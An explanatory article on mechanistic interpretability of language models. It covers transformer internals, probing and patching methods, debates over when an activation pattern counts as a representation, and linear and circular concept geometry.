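# Finding Concepts, Transformations and Analogies Inside Large Language Models

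## How a language model processes text, and what concepts, transformations and analogies are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Given "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to", a current model continues with "China". Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the network predicts text well. They do not write in a rule about capitals. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these mechanisms by reading the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer, and by changing some of those numbers to see what happens to the answer.

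A correct answer does not show how the network reached it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The network might answer "China" because it picks up the link between Athens and Greece and applies it to Beijing. Or it might use a similar shortcut: "Beijing" and "China" may occur together so often in the training text that the first half of the sentence does not affect the answer.

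Researchers mainly study where in the network a model represents concepts, relations and analogies, and how it learns them during training. They also study whether these show in what the model writes, including the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer.

### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models share one design, the transformer. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to" comes to eight tokens, one per word. The model looks each token up in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers. The word "to" occurs twice in the sentence,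 and in most current models both occurrences start out with exactly the same vector. (Older designs added information about word order at this stage. Most newer ones bring it in later, inside the attention heads.)

The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Gaperon. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. If x stands for the vectors entering a layer, the layer computes x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′), and x″ passes to the next layer.

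Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers pass information to one another. Because the parts only add to it, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything earlier parts have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the sum follows from the design and so holds for models of any size, leaving aside a rescaling step that the equations above omit.

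An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. With eight positions, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the residual stream alone contains just over a million numbers for this short sentence. To find "Greece" or "capital of" inside the model, researchers have to search lists like these.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head at the final "to" computes a query from the vector there and a key from the vector at each position up to and including that one. It compares the query with every key (by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products) and turns the results into weights that sum to one. If "Beijing" gets a weight of 0.8, then four fifths of what the head copies comes from the position of "Beijing". A different set of learned weights determines what the head copies, by picking out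 some of the information at the source and writing it into the stream at the destination. Researchers can therefore study where a head copies from separately from what it copies. Each head handles a narrow slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 numbers wide, so many heads can write to it without interfering with each other.

Heads can copy only from the current position and earlier ones. The activation at "Greece" can therefore contain information from "Athens", but the activation at "Athens" cannot depend on the word "Greece" three tokens later. It may well still contain the knowledge, learned in training, that Athens is a Greek city. Many experiments focus on the final token because only the activation there can draw on information from the whole prompt, and the model's prediction comes from that position.

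The MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies a simple non-linear function to each coordinate, and shrinks the result back to the original width. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is called a neuron. Its incoming weights determine the pattern it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream when active. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a kind of memory, with the incoming weights as the key and the outgoing weights as the stored value. They report that individual neurons often raise the scores of a cluster of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media". In the Athens sentence, an MLP at the position of "Beijing" could add facts about the city that the word's spelling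 does not contain.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "China", "Beijing" and "Greece", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Models produce their written reasoning in the same way, so each token of it becomes input for those that follow.

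The prompt doesn't specify the relation. If we replace "Greece" with "Europe", the right continuation becomes "Asia", even though the words around "Beijing" are the same. A model that gets both versions right has inferred the task from the example in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning and usually demonstrate it with several examples in a row. For instance, a model continues "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Italy:" with "Rome". The weights don't change, so whatever the model has "learned" from the examples exists only in the activations, and it can reach the final position only through the attention heads.

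### Concepts, relations and transformations

A concept here is what a model treats as the same across different wordings. "Greece", "the Hellenic Republic" and the French "Grèce" are different strings of tokens, but if the model handles them alike when their meaning matters, it has a concept of Greece. Concepts can be things, such as Athens, properties, such as being large, or categories, such as city. A model can also have concepts that people have no word for.

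A word has many properties besides the concept it expresses. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), whose tests of adding and subtracting word vectors supply the Athens example, illustrates this with "boat". A boat floats on water and carries people, but the word "boat" is also lower-case, begins with b, rhymes with "coat" and is a singular noun. Predicting text requires all of this information at one time or another, and a model's activations mix it together. The Athens analogy depends on Athens being a capital and being in Greece. The same activation may also contain the irrelevant fact that "Athens" has six letters, so anyone looking for the concept has to separate the two kinds of information.

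A relation is a link between items. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguishes properties, which she calls attributes, from relations by the number of arguments they take. An attribute takes one, as in LARGE(x), and a relation takes two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). "Large" is an attribute of Beijing, while "capital of" is a relation between Beijing and China. The order of the items matters, because Athens is the capital of Greece but Greece is not the capital of Athens.

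A transformation is a relation used as an operation. The relation "capital of" is true or false of a pair. The corresponding transformation takes one item and returns the other, so it maps Athens to Greece and Beijing to China. The reverse transformation maps France to Paris. Some relations work poorly as operations. "Is a city in" works well enough from city to country, but from country to city it has hundreds of correct outputs. When Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) assembled 50,000 analogies to test language models in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, they removed relations that allow several answers, such as "interested in", and relations whose answer changes over time, such as "head of state".

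Representing a relation and applying the transformation based on it could be separate abilities for a network. Lee and colleagues use the prompt "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". To complete it by analogy, a model has to extract the authorship relation from the first pair and then apply it to *1984*. A model might extract the relation but fail to apply it, in which case its activations would contain information about authorship, but it would not produce "George Orwell".

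### Analogy and similarity

An analogy is a match between two pairs, or two larger situations, in which the relations correspond whether or not the items resemble each other (Gentner, 2025, in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*). Psychologists at first worked mostly with four-term problems, which have the same form as the Athens sentence. For example, when asked "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", people answer "fox".

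Gentner argued that the quality of an analogy depends on the relation its two sides share, not on how much they have in common overall. For example, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and 3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400. By most standards 3 is more like 2 than like 200, yet the first analogy is no better than the second, because the relation "twice as great" holds in both.

Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes an analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain, the base, to the domain that needs explaining, the target. Its main example compares the atom to the solar system. A listener first matches the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The listener then ignores attributes of individual objects, such as the sun being yellow, and carries over relations between objects, inferring that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun.

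An analogy also leaves out some relations. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, and grammatically the two facts look the same, but only the first carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this with a systematicity principle, which says that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit depend on one another. If the masses were reversed, the sun would have to revolve around the planet. Temperature has no part in that system, so the listener ignores it. The connections within the system are higher-order relations because they link whole statements instead of objects. For example, the attraction *causes* the revolving.

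Sorting comparisons by what the two sides share gives four cases, all with examples from Gentner.

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | few | many | The atom is like our solar system |
| Mere appearance | many | few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
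| Anomaly | few | few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Gentner treats the difference between analogy and literal similarity as a matter of degree, and the Athens example falls somewhere in the middle. The two pairs share a relation, but their members are also alike, since Athens and Beijing are both large, old capital cities and Greece and China are both countries. Systematicity doesn't apply, because the sentence involves a single relation rather than a system of relations. This makes the example convenient but a rather weak test of analogy. A model could produce "China" by naming the country most strongly associated with Beijing.

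Lee and colleagues included checks for this in their test set. They gave each model the prompt with parts missing, for instance "1984 is to" with nothing before it. If the model still produced "George Orwell", they discarded the item, because the model had evidently not needed the first pair. They also asked for the facts directly, with prompts such as "The author of 1984 is", to make sure that a model that got the analogy wrong did know who wrote the book. "Beijing is to" might well fail the first check in many models.

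Gentner meant attributes and relations to describe how people interpret a situation, and wrote them as discrete statements with slots for objects. A transformer has vectors and components that add to them, but no such slots. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything in those vectors functions as the relation "capital of", with Athens in one slot and Greece in the other.

### Five ways of examining activations

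Sharkey and colleagues divide the experimental work by its starting point. Some researchers take the network apart and ask what each component does. Others start with a concept the network might use and look for the component that corresponds to it. Both groups use mostly the same tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, without changing the model. For example, to test whether the activations distinguish capitals from other cities, researchers could record the activation at the end of each of several hundred city names, label each city as a capital or not, train the probe on half of the cities and test it on the rest.

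In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a prompt about the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Researchers first add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". They then restore the original activations at one layer and position at a time, and measure how much of the lost probability each restoration recovers.

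Ablation removes a component or a direction in activation space and leaves the rest of the model running. Researchers typically set the component's output to zero or to its average over many texts. For example, they might ablate one attention head while the model completes a list of countries with their capitals, and count how many more capitals it gets wrong.

In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. A simple way to get such a vector is to average the activations over many French sentences and subtract the average over many English ones. Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model continues an English text should push it towards French.

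The logit lens applies the unembedding, which the model normally uses only after its last layer, to the output of an intermediate layer. This gives a list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there, and it requires no training or labels. For the Athens sentence, a researcher could apply the lens at the final "to" after each of the 32 layers and note the first layer at which "China" ranks highest.

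## When an internal pattern counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an activation. On that usage every list of numbers inside a model is a representation, and it is trivially true that language models represent things. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. For them, a representation of Greece is an internal state that stands in for Greece and helps to explain how the system deals with Greece. Researchers who report finding a concept inside a model usually need this stricter sense, and their argument tends to have three premises:

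1. A pattern of activations carries information about the concept.
2. The model uses that information to produce its output.
3. The pattern does the same job across different wordings.

They conclude that the pattern represents the concept. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed information and use as criteria and added that the pattern must be able to be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replaced the requirement about error with something close to premise 3, that the pattern supports behaviour which holds up when circumstances change a little. Experiments can make each of the three premises look true when it is false.

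### Information, and what a probe learns by itself

Both philosophers measure information as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the cities on a list are capitals, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen city is a capital is one bit. An activation carries one bit of information about whether the city is a capital if it removes all of that uncertainty, and zero bits if it removes none.

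Yetman's condition requires only that the mutual information be above zero, which is very easy to satisfy. Anyone with an atlas can tell from the name "Beijing" whether the city is a capital, so the token's embedding carries the full bit before the model has computed anything. Mutual information doesn't measure how much computation it takes to extract the answer, and in an experiment the probe may be doing that computation.

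Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called predicting the random labels a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

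| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the large non-linear probe learns nonsense labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

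Control tasks have problems too. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected that random labels don't behave like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model reached 74.48 per cent on random labels. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite.

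Researchers still use the idea, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the standard baseline. Many newer probes leave less room for memorising because they are just the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probes of this kind with both random directions and random labels.

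In the capitals example, testing the probe on unseen cities rules out memorised labels, but the probe may still be detecting something correlated with being a capital, such as size or fame.

### Use, and the pathway that was dormant

A system can also contain information that doesn't affect behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing works, although a driver's behaviour depends only on the streets. Language models can likewise contain information that plays no part in their answers, so researchers intervene, usually by activation patching. If they copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction from one run into another, and the output changes as expected for the concept, it seems natural to conclude that the model uses that direction.

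Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input, a number x, unchanged. It has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

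The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) when it runs on 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it runs on 5. Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. A researcher could instead patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ along this direction because the first unit differs, and removing the difference moves both units by 2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but the third unit still holds the old value and the patch has opened a path through the second unit that the network never uses. The researcher could wrongly conclude that this direction is where the network stores x.

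Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads a sentence that introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and then describes John handing something over. It has to name the recipient, "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and that heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

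Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP's hidden layer for a direction containing the signal. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. The direction they found cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the entire hidden layer made the preference slightly stronger. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. The hidden layer has 3,072 neurons and the MLP outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden layer's space have no effect on the output. A direction trained in the residual stream after layer 8 cut the preference by 140.7 per cent, so that the model favoured the wrong name on average. It kept about nine tenths of this effect after a comparable part was removed.

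In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, which they had helped to develop, and argued that the trimming test rejects good directions too. They trimmed the correct direction in the toy network, that of the third unit, and calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This is a mistake, because trimming shortens the direction to a length of about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of one. With the length restored, the output is 5. But the illusory direction also passes the test, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects a single output, so the test is informative only in larger networks. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are partly a matter of convention, since rotating the hidden layer can put the illusory direction in the third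 unit's role.

The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a null result. They point out that the preference for a name can halve without changing the answer, for example when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three effects of this size together would flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction that only forces the answer "Paris" would pass such a test.

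Both teams found the signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction changed about 70 to 75 per cent of answers. A patch is therefore decent evidence that the model uses the direction if it works on examples not used to choose that direction and its effect does not depend on a disconnected part of the activation.

### Why the search needs limits

To show more than the use of a single concept, some researchers write down a small algorithm and test whether the network implements it. For the Athens sentence, one algorithm might carry over the relation from the first pair, while another might take a shortcut and ignore that pair.

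Researchers compare an algorithm with a network using an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers stand for a variable in the algorithm, such as the relation. Researchers swap those numbers between two runs, convert the result back into an ordinary activation, and let the network finish. They then measure how often the network's answer matches the one the algorithm would give after the same swap. If the match rate is high, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

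Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, this procedure can match any algorithm to any network that meets five conditions. It must be possible to list the inputs, even if the list is infinite, as it is for all finite texts. Every input must produce a different activation at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have an activation that leads to it. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task. Roughly, because every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that produces that answer, so the map does the computing. Both accounts of the Athens sentence could therefore get a perfect score on the same network.

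In practice, maps this powerful are not hard to train. Sutter and colleagues used the task with the two names and Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They tested how well the models fitted an algorithm that first works out the order of the names and then picks one. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted models with random, untrained weights 100 per cent of the time. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into learned features, can also return plausible-looking features from random networks.

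Restricting the maps to linear ones, essentially rotations of the activation space, makes the claim informative again. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But the restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions. If a model stores something in a curved shape, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring the linear result. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task themselves.

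Testing on new material helps with maps of any kind. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but they scored low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. A map that captured how the model handles name order should not depend on particular names.

### The same job across wordings

A pattern can pass the tests for information and use on one kind of prompt but play no such role on others. Yetman thinks a representation should explain more than a model's behavior on one kind of prompt. For example, someone with a map of Toronto can get from any point in the city to any other, and the map would explain little if it worked for only one route. Harding instead ties representation to a particular task, which is easier to test but makes each finding narrower.

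Yetman describes a translation program that shows how easily a system can appear to generalise. It stores words as sets of letter pairs and translates a new word by finding the closest match. Because it has stored "kitten", it correctly translates "kitty", which it has not seen before, as *chaton*. Yetman accepts that the program has representations, but they are representations of spelling. It would probably also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because "kitchen" shares three letter pairs with "kitten", just as "kitty" does. So a test of whether a model has a concept of Greece needs phrases that look different but refer to the country, such as "Greece" and "the Hellenic Republic", and similar-looking words with other meanings, such as "grease".

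In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call these two requirements sensitivity and specificity. Their example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, descriptions that don't name the bridge, and pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also be active in these cases, so the researchers checked that this one reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

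The most extreme alternative to representation is a huge table of memorised inputs and outputs. In a study that Yetman discusses, Li and colleagues tested this possibility by training a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model then made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with a quarter of the possible game tree missing, it still reached 99.98 per cent on ordinary games, many of which it could not have memorised. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that probes could read the board state from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so an internal board would give those move lists a shared representation, as a concept does for different wordings of the same idea.

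A pattern can be required to hold across more or less variation. Different components can also meet different requirements. In some tasks, one set of attention heads drives the answer and a different set encodes the relation in the same way across formats.

### Error, degrees of understanding and concepts without names

Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong, because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a model incorrectly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, but this makes sense only if an activation can represent a noun as a verb. Some definitions of information rule that out. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske holds that a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Mutual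 information allows exceptions because it is a statistical measure.

Yetman agrees that representations can be inaccurate but does not make this part of the definition, because whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it. A map with the right highways and the wrong side streets works for a driver who stays on the highways, while an accurate map held upside down leads a driver astray. This seems right as a point about definitions, but errors are still useful in experiments. If a model's output gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, researchers can check whether the activation at "Sydney" reads as "capital", and whether changing it corrects the answer. If both are true, they have explained the mistake, which they could not have done from a probe's accuracy alone.

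A representation also needs a standard by which an activation can be wrong and not merely unusual. Beckmann and Queloz, following the philosophers Mollo and Millière, argue that training provides this standard. Training keeps internal states that help to predict text. If training kept a state because it helped predict text about the Golden Gate Bridge, then that state's function is to represent the bridge, and it is wrong when it activates for something else.

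Beckmann and Queloz also argue that understanding comes in three levels rather than being all or nothing. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects concepts into facts, such as that Athens is the capital of Greece. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that produces them. This third level doesn't suit facts like capitals, since no rule predicts that China's capital is Beijing. One model can use all these mechanisms alongside crude word statistics, even within a single task, so it is more informative to ask which mechanism produced a given answer than whether the model understands. Critics who think that understanding requires more than internal organisation can accept these distinctions without calling any of the levels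 understanding.

All of this assumes that researchers know which concept to look for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that models may use concepts for which humans have no adequate counterpart. Part of the argument is mathematical. Any distinction between internal states can be defined by the set of states on one side of it. If activations can vary continuously, there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many finite descriptions, so most distinctions have no finite description. This argument is weaker for real networks, which have finitely many states, because every distinction can then be described by listing states, though the list may be impractically long. Ten on/off units have 1,024 states, and the number of possible sets of those states has 309 digits.

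This shows only that there is room for untranslatable concepts. A glass of water also has more possible properties than anyone could describe, yet it has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the model doesn't use most distinctions and that only experiments can settle whether it uses any that humans cannot express. They are more persuasive when they argue that probes need labels, which people choose, and that this helps explain why researchers keep finding familiar concepts. They propose looking for patterns that researchers can reliably locate, that change the output when altered, and that no one has managed to interpret.

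Such a pattern would be hard to tell from one that nobody has understood yet. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves. Researchers had not expected this method, but they later came to understand it.

### A checklist for claims about representation

We can use three tests to judge whether a model represents a particular concept or relation, and each test has a safeguard against the false positives described above.

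| Criterion | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe reads the concept from the activations | Use a simple probe, test it on unseen items, and compare it with random labels or directions |
| Causally used | Patching, ablating or steering the pattern changes the output as the concept predicts | Test on unseen examples, limit the complexity of any learned map, and check for disconnected directions |
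| Invariant across formats | The same pattern does the same job in other wordings, languages or prompt layouts | Choose wordings that differ on the surface, and include similar wordings with a different meaning |

If a pattern passes only the first test, decodability, we know that the information is available. If the model also uses the pattern causally, the pattern may still be specific to one prompt format. A pattern that is decodable and invariant may have no effect on the answer.

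## Concepts as directions and curved shapes in activation space

Most researchers who search for a concept inside a model look for a direction. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a vector describes a direction and distance to move in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, moving an activation along the right vector makes it express more of a particular concept, such as being a capital city.

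*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts Smith's 2024 distinction between strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, networks represent all their concepts as directions, while in the weak version they represent only some of them this way. One clear counterexample would refute the strong version, but it is hard to see what would refute the weak one.

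### Finding a direction and steering with it

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and researchers want a direction for "capital city". Three ordinary cities have the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Three capitals have the activations (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2).

The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Here it gives (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). To score a city, researchers project its activation onto this direction, which here means taking the first number. The ordinary cities score 0, 1 and 2, and the capitals score 2, 3 and 4. The groups overlap at 2, so no threshold separates them.

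A linear probe instead learns weights w and a constant b, so that w·h + b is positive when the activation h belongs to a capital and negative when it doesn't. With weights (1, −1) and a constant of −1, every capital scores 1 and every ordinary city scores −1. The probe does better because both groups vary in the same way, perhaps with the size of the city, and subtracting the second number from the first cancels this variation.

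The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. In this example, the difference of means, (2, 0), is better for steering because adding it moves each ordinary city exactly onto one of the capitals. Adding the probe's weights to (0, 0) gives (1, −1), which the probe scores as a capital, but no real city has an activation like that, and its effect on the later layers may be unpredictable.

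To steer a real model, researchers add αv to the activation at a chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. If α is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the text often degrades.

### How word pairs, probes and steering fit together

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three reasons researchers called a concept "linear": the differences between pairs of words all point the same way, a linear probe can detect the concept, or adding a vector can change it. The paper shows how the three are related at the model's last step.

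At that step the model has a vector λ for the context and an unembedding vector γ(y) for each word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). They define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. For example, changing male to female turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". The concept has a linear representation if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point in the same direction, g.

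It follows that g also works as a probe. The softmax divides the probabilities of "queen" and "king" by the same sum, which cancels in their ratio:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a λ·g

Here a is a positive number that depends on the pair. If the context allows only "king" or "queen", the log odds between them are therefore a linear function of the context vector.

Steering adds a vector s to λ. This changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by s·g, so s·g has to be positive. Adding s also shouldn't change other concepts, such as whether the word starts with a capital letter. If k is the direction from "king" to "King", then s·k has to be zero. The word-pair direction g may not work as s, because g·k can be nonzero.

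To convert g into s, Park and colleagues need an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The usual rule multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, but nothing in training favours it. If we double the first number in every unembedding vector and halve the first number in every context vector, the model's predictions stay the same. But under the usual rule, the concept directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart.

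Park and colleagues instead require that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They call a rule with this property a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept tells us nothing about its value on the other. They then use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each number varies across the vocabulary and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the two numbers in the example were originally uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. After the doubling, the first has a variance of 4, so the formula divides its contribution by 4. The inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is then 2 × 2 / 4 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the right angle is back. The same matrix gives the steering vector, s = Cov(γ)⁻¹g.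 The proof allows a whole family of such rules, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing this one.

They tested the account on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. The pairs agreed with the direction far more than random pairs did for all 27 concepts except the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. To test steering, they gave the model the prompt "Long live the", for which its top prediction was "king". As they added more of the male–female vector, "queen" rose to first place and "king" dropped out of the top five.

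They also found that most unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles under the new inner product, but this is weaker evidence because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle. Lee, Canby and colleagues cite later work showing that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. They also point out that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas most probing and steering is done in the middle of the network.

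### Weekdays and months on a circle

A straight line suits a concept that ranges between two extremes, such as size, but the days of the week repeat in a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around one circle and the months around another.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), each day is about 51 degrees from the next. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. The vector from one day to the next also varies, from (−0.38, 0.78) between Monday and Tuesday to (0, −0.87) between Thursday and Friday. Over the whole week these vectors add up to zero, so their average gives no direction. But rotating any day by about 51 degrees gives the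 next day.

A representation can take up two dimensions without being a single two-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues call a representation reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible in the first way, and a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, in the second. The weekday circle is much harder to split, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to a couple of values. Real data never fit the definition perfectly, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible each representation was.

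They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions about days and months and intervened on the circles. The answers changed in ways that suggested the models used the circles for calendar arithmetic.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it could in principle rotate August halfway round the circle instead.

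They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. At the final token, both are available just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer begins to appear just after it. But their probes could not reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

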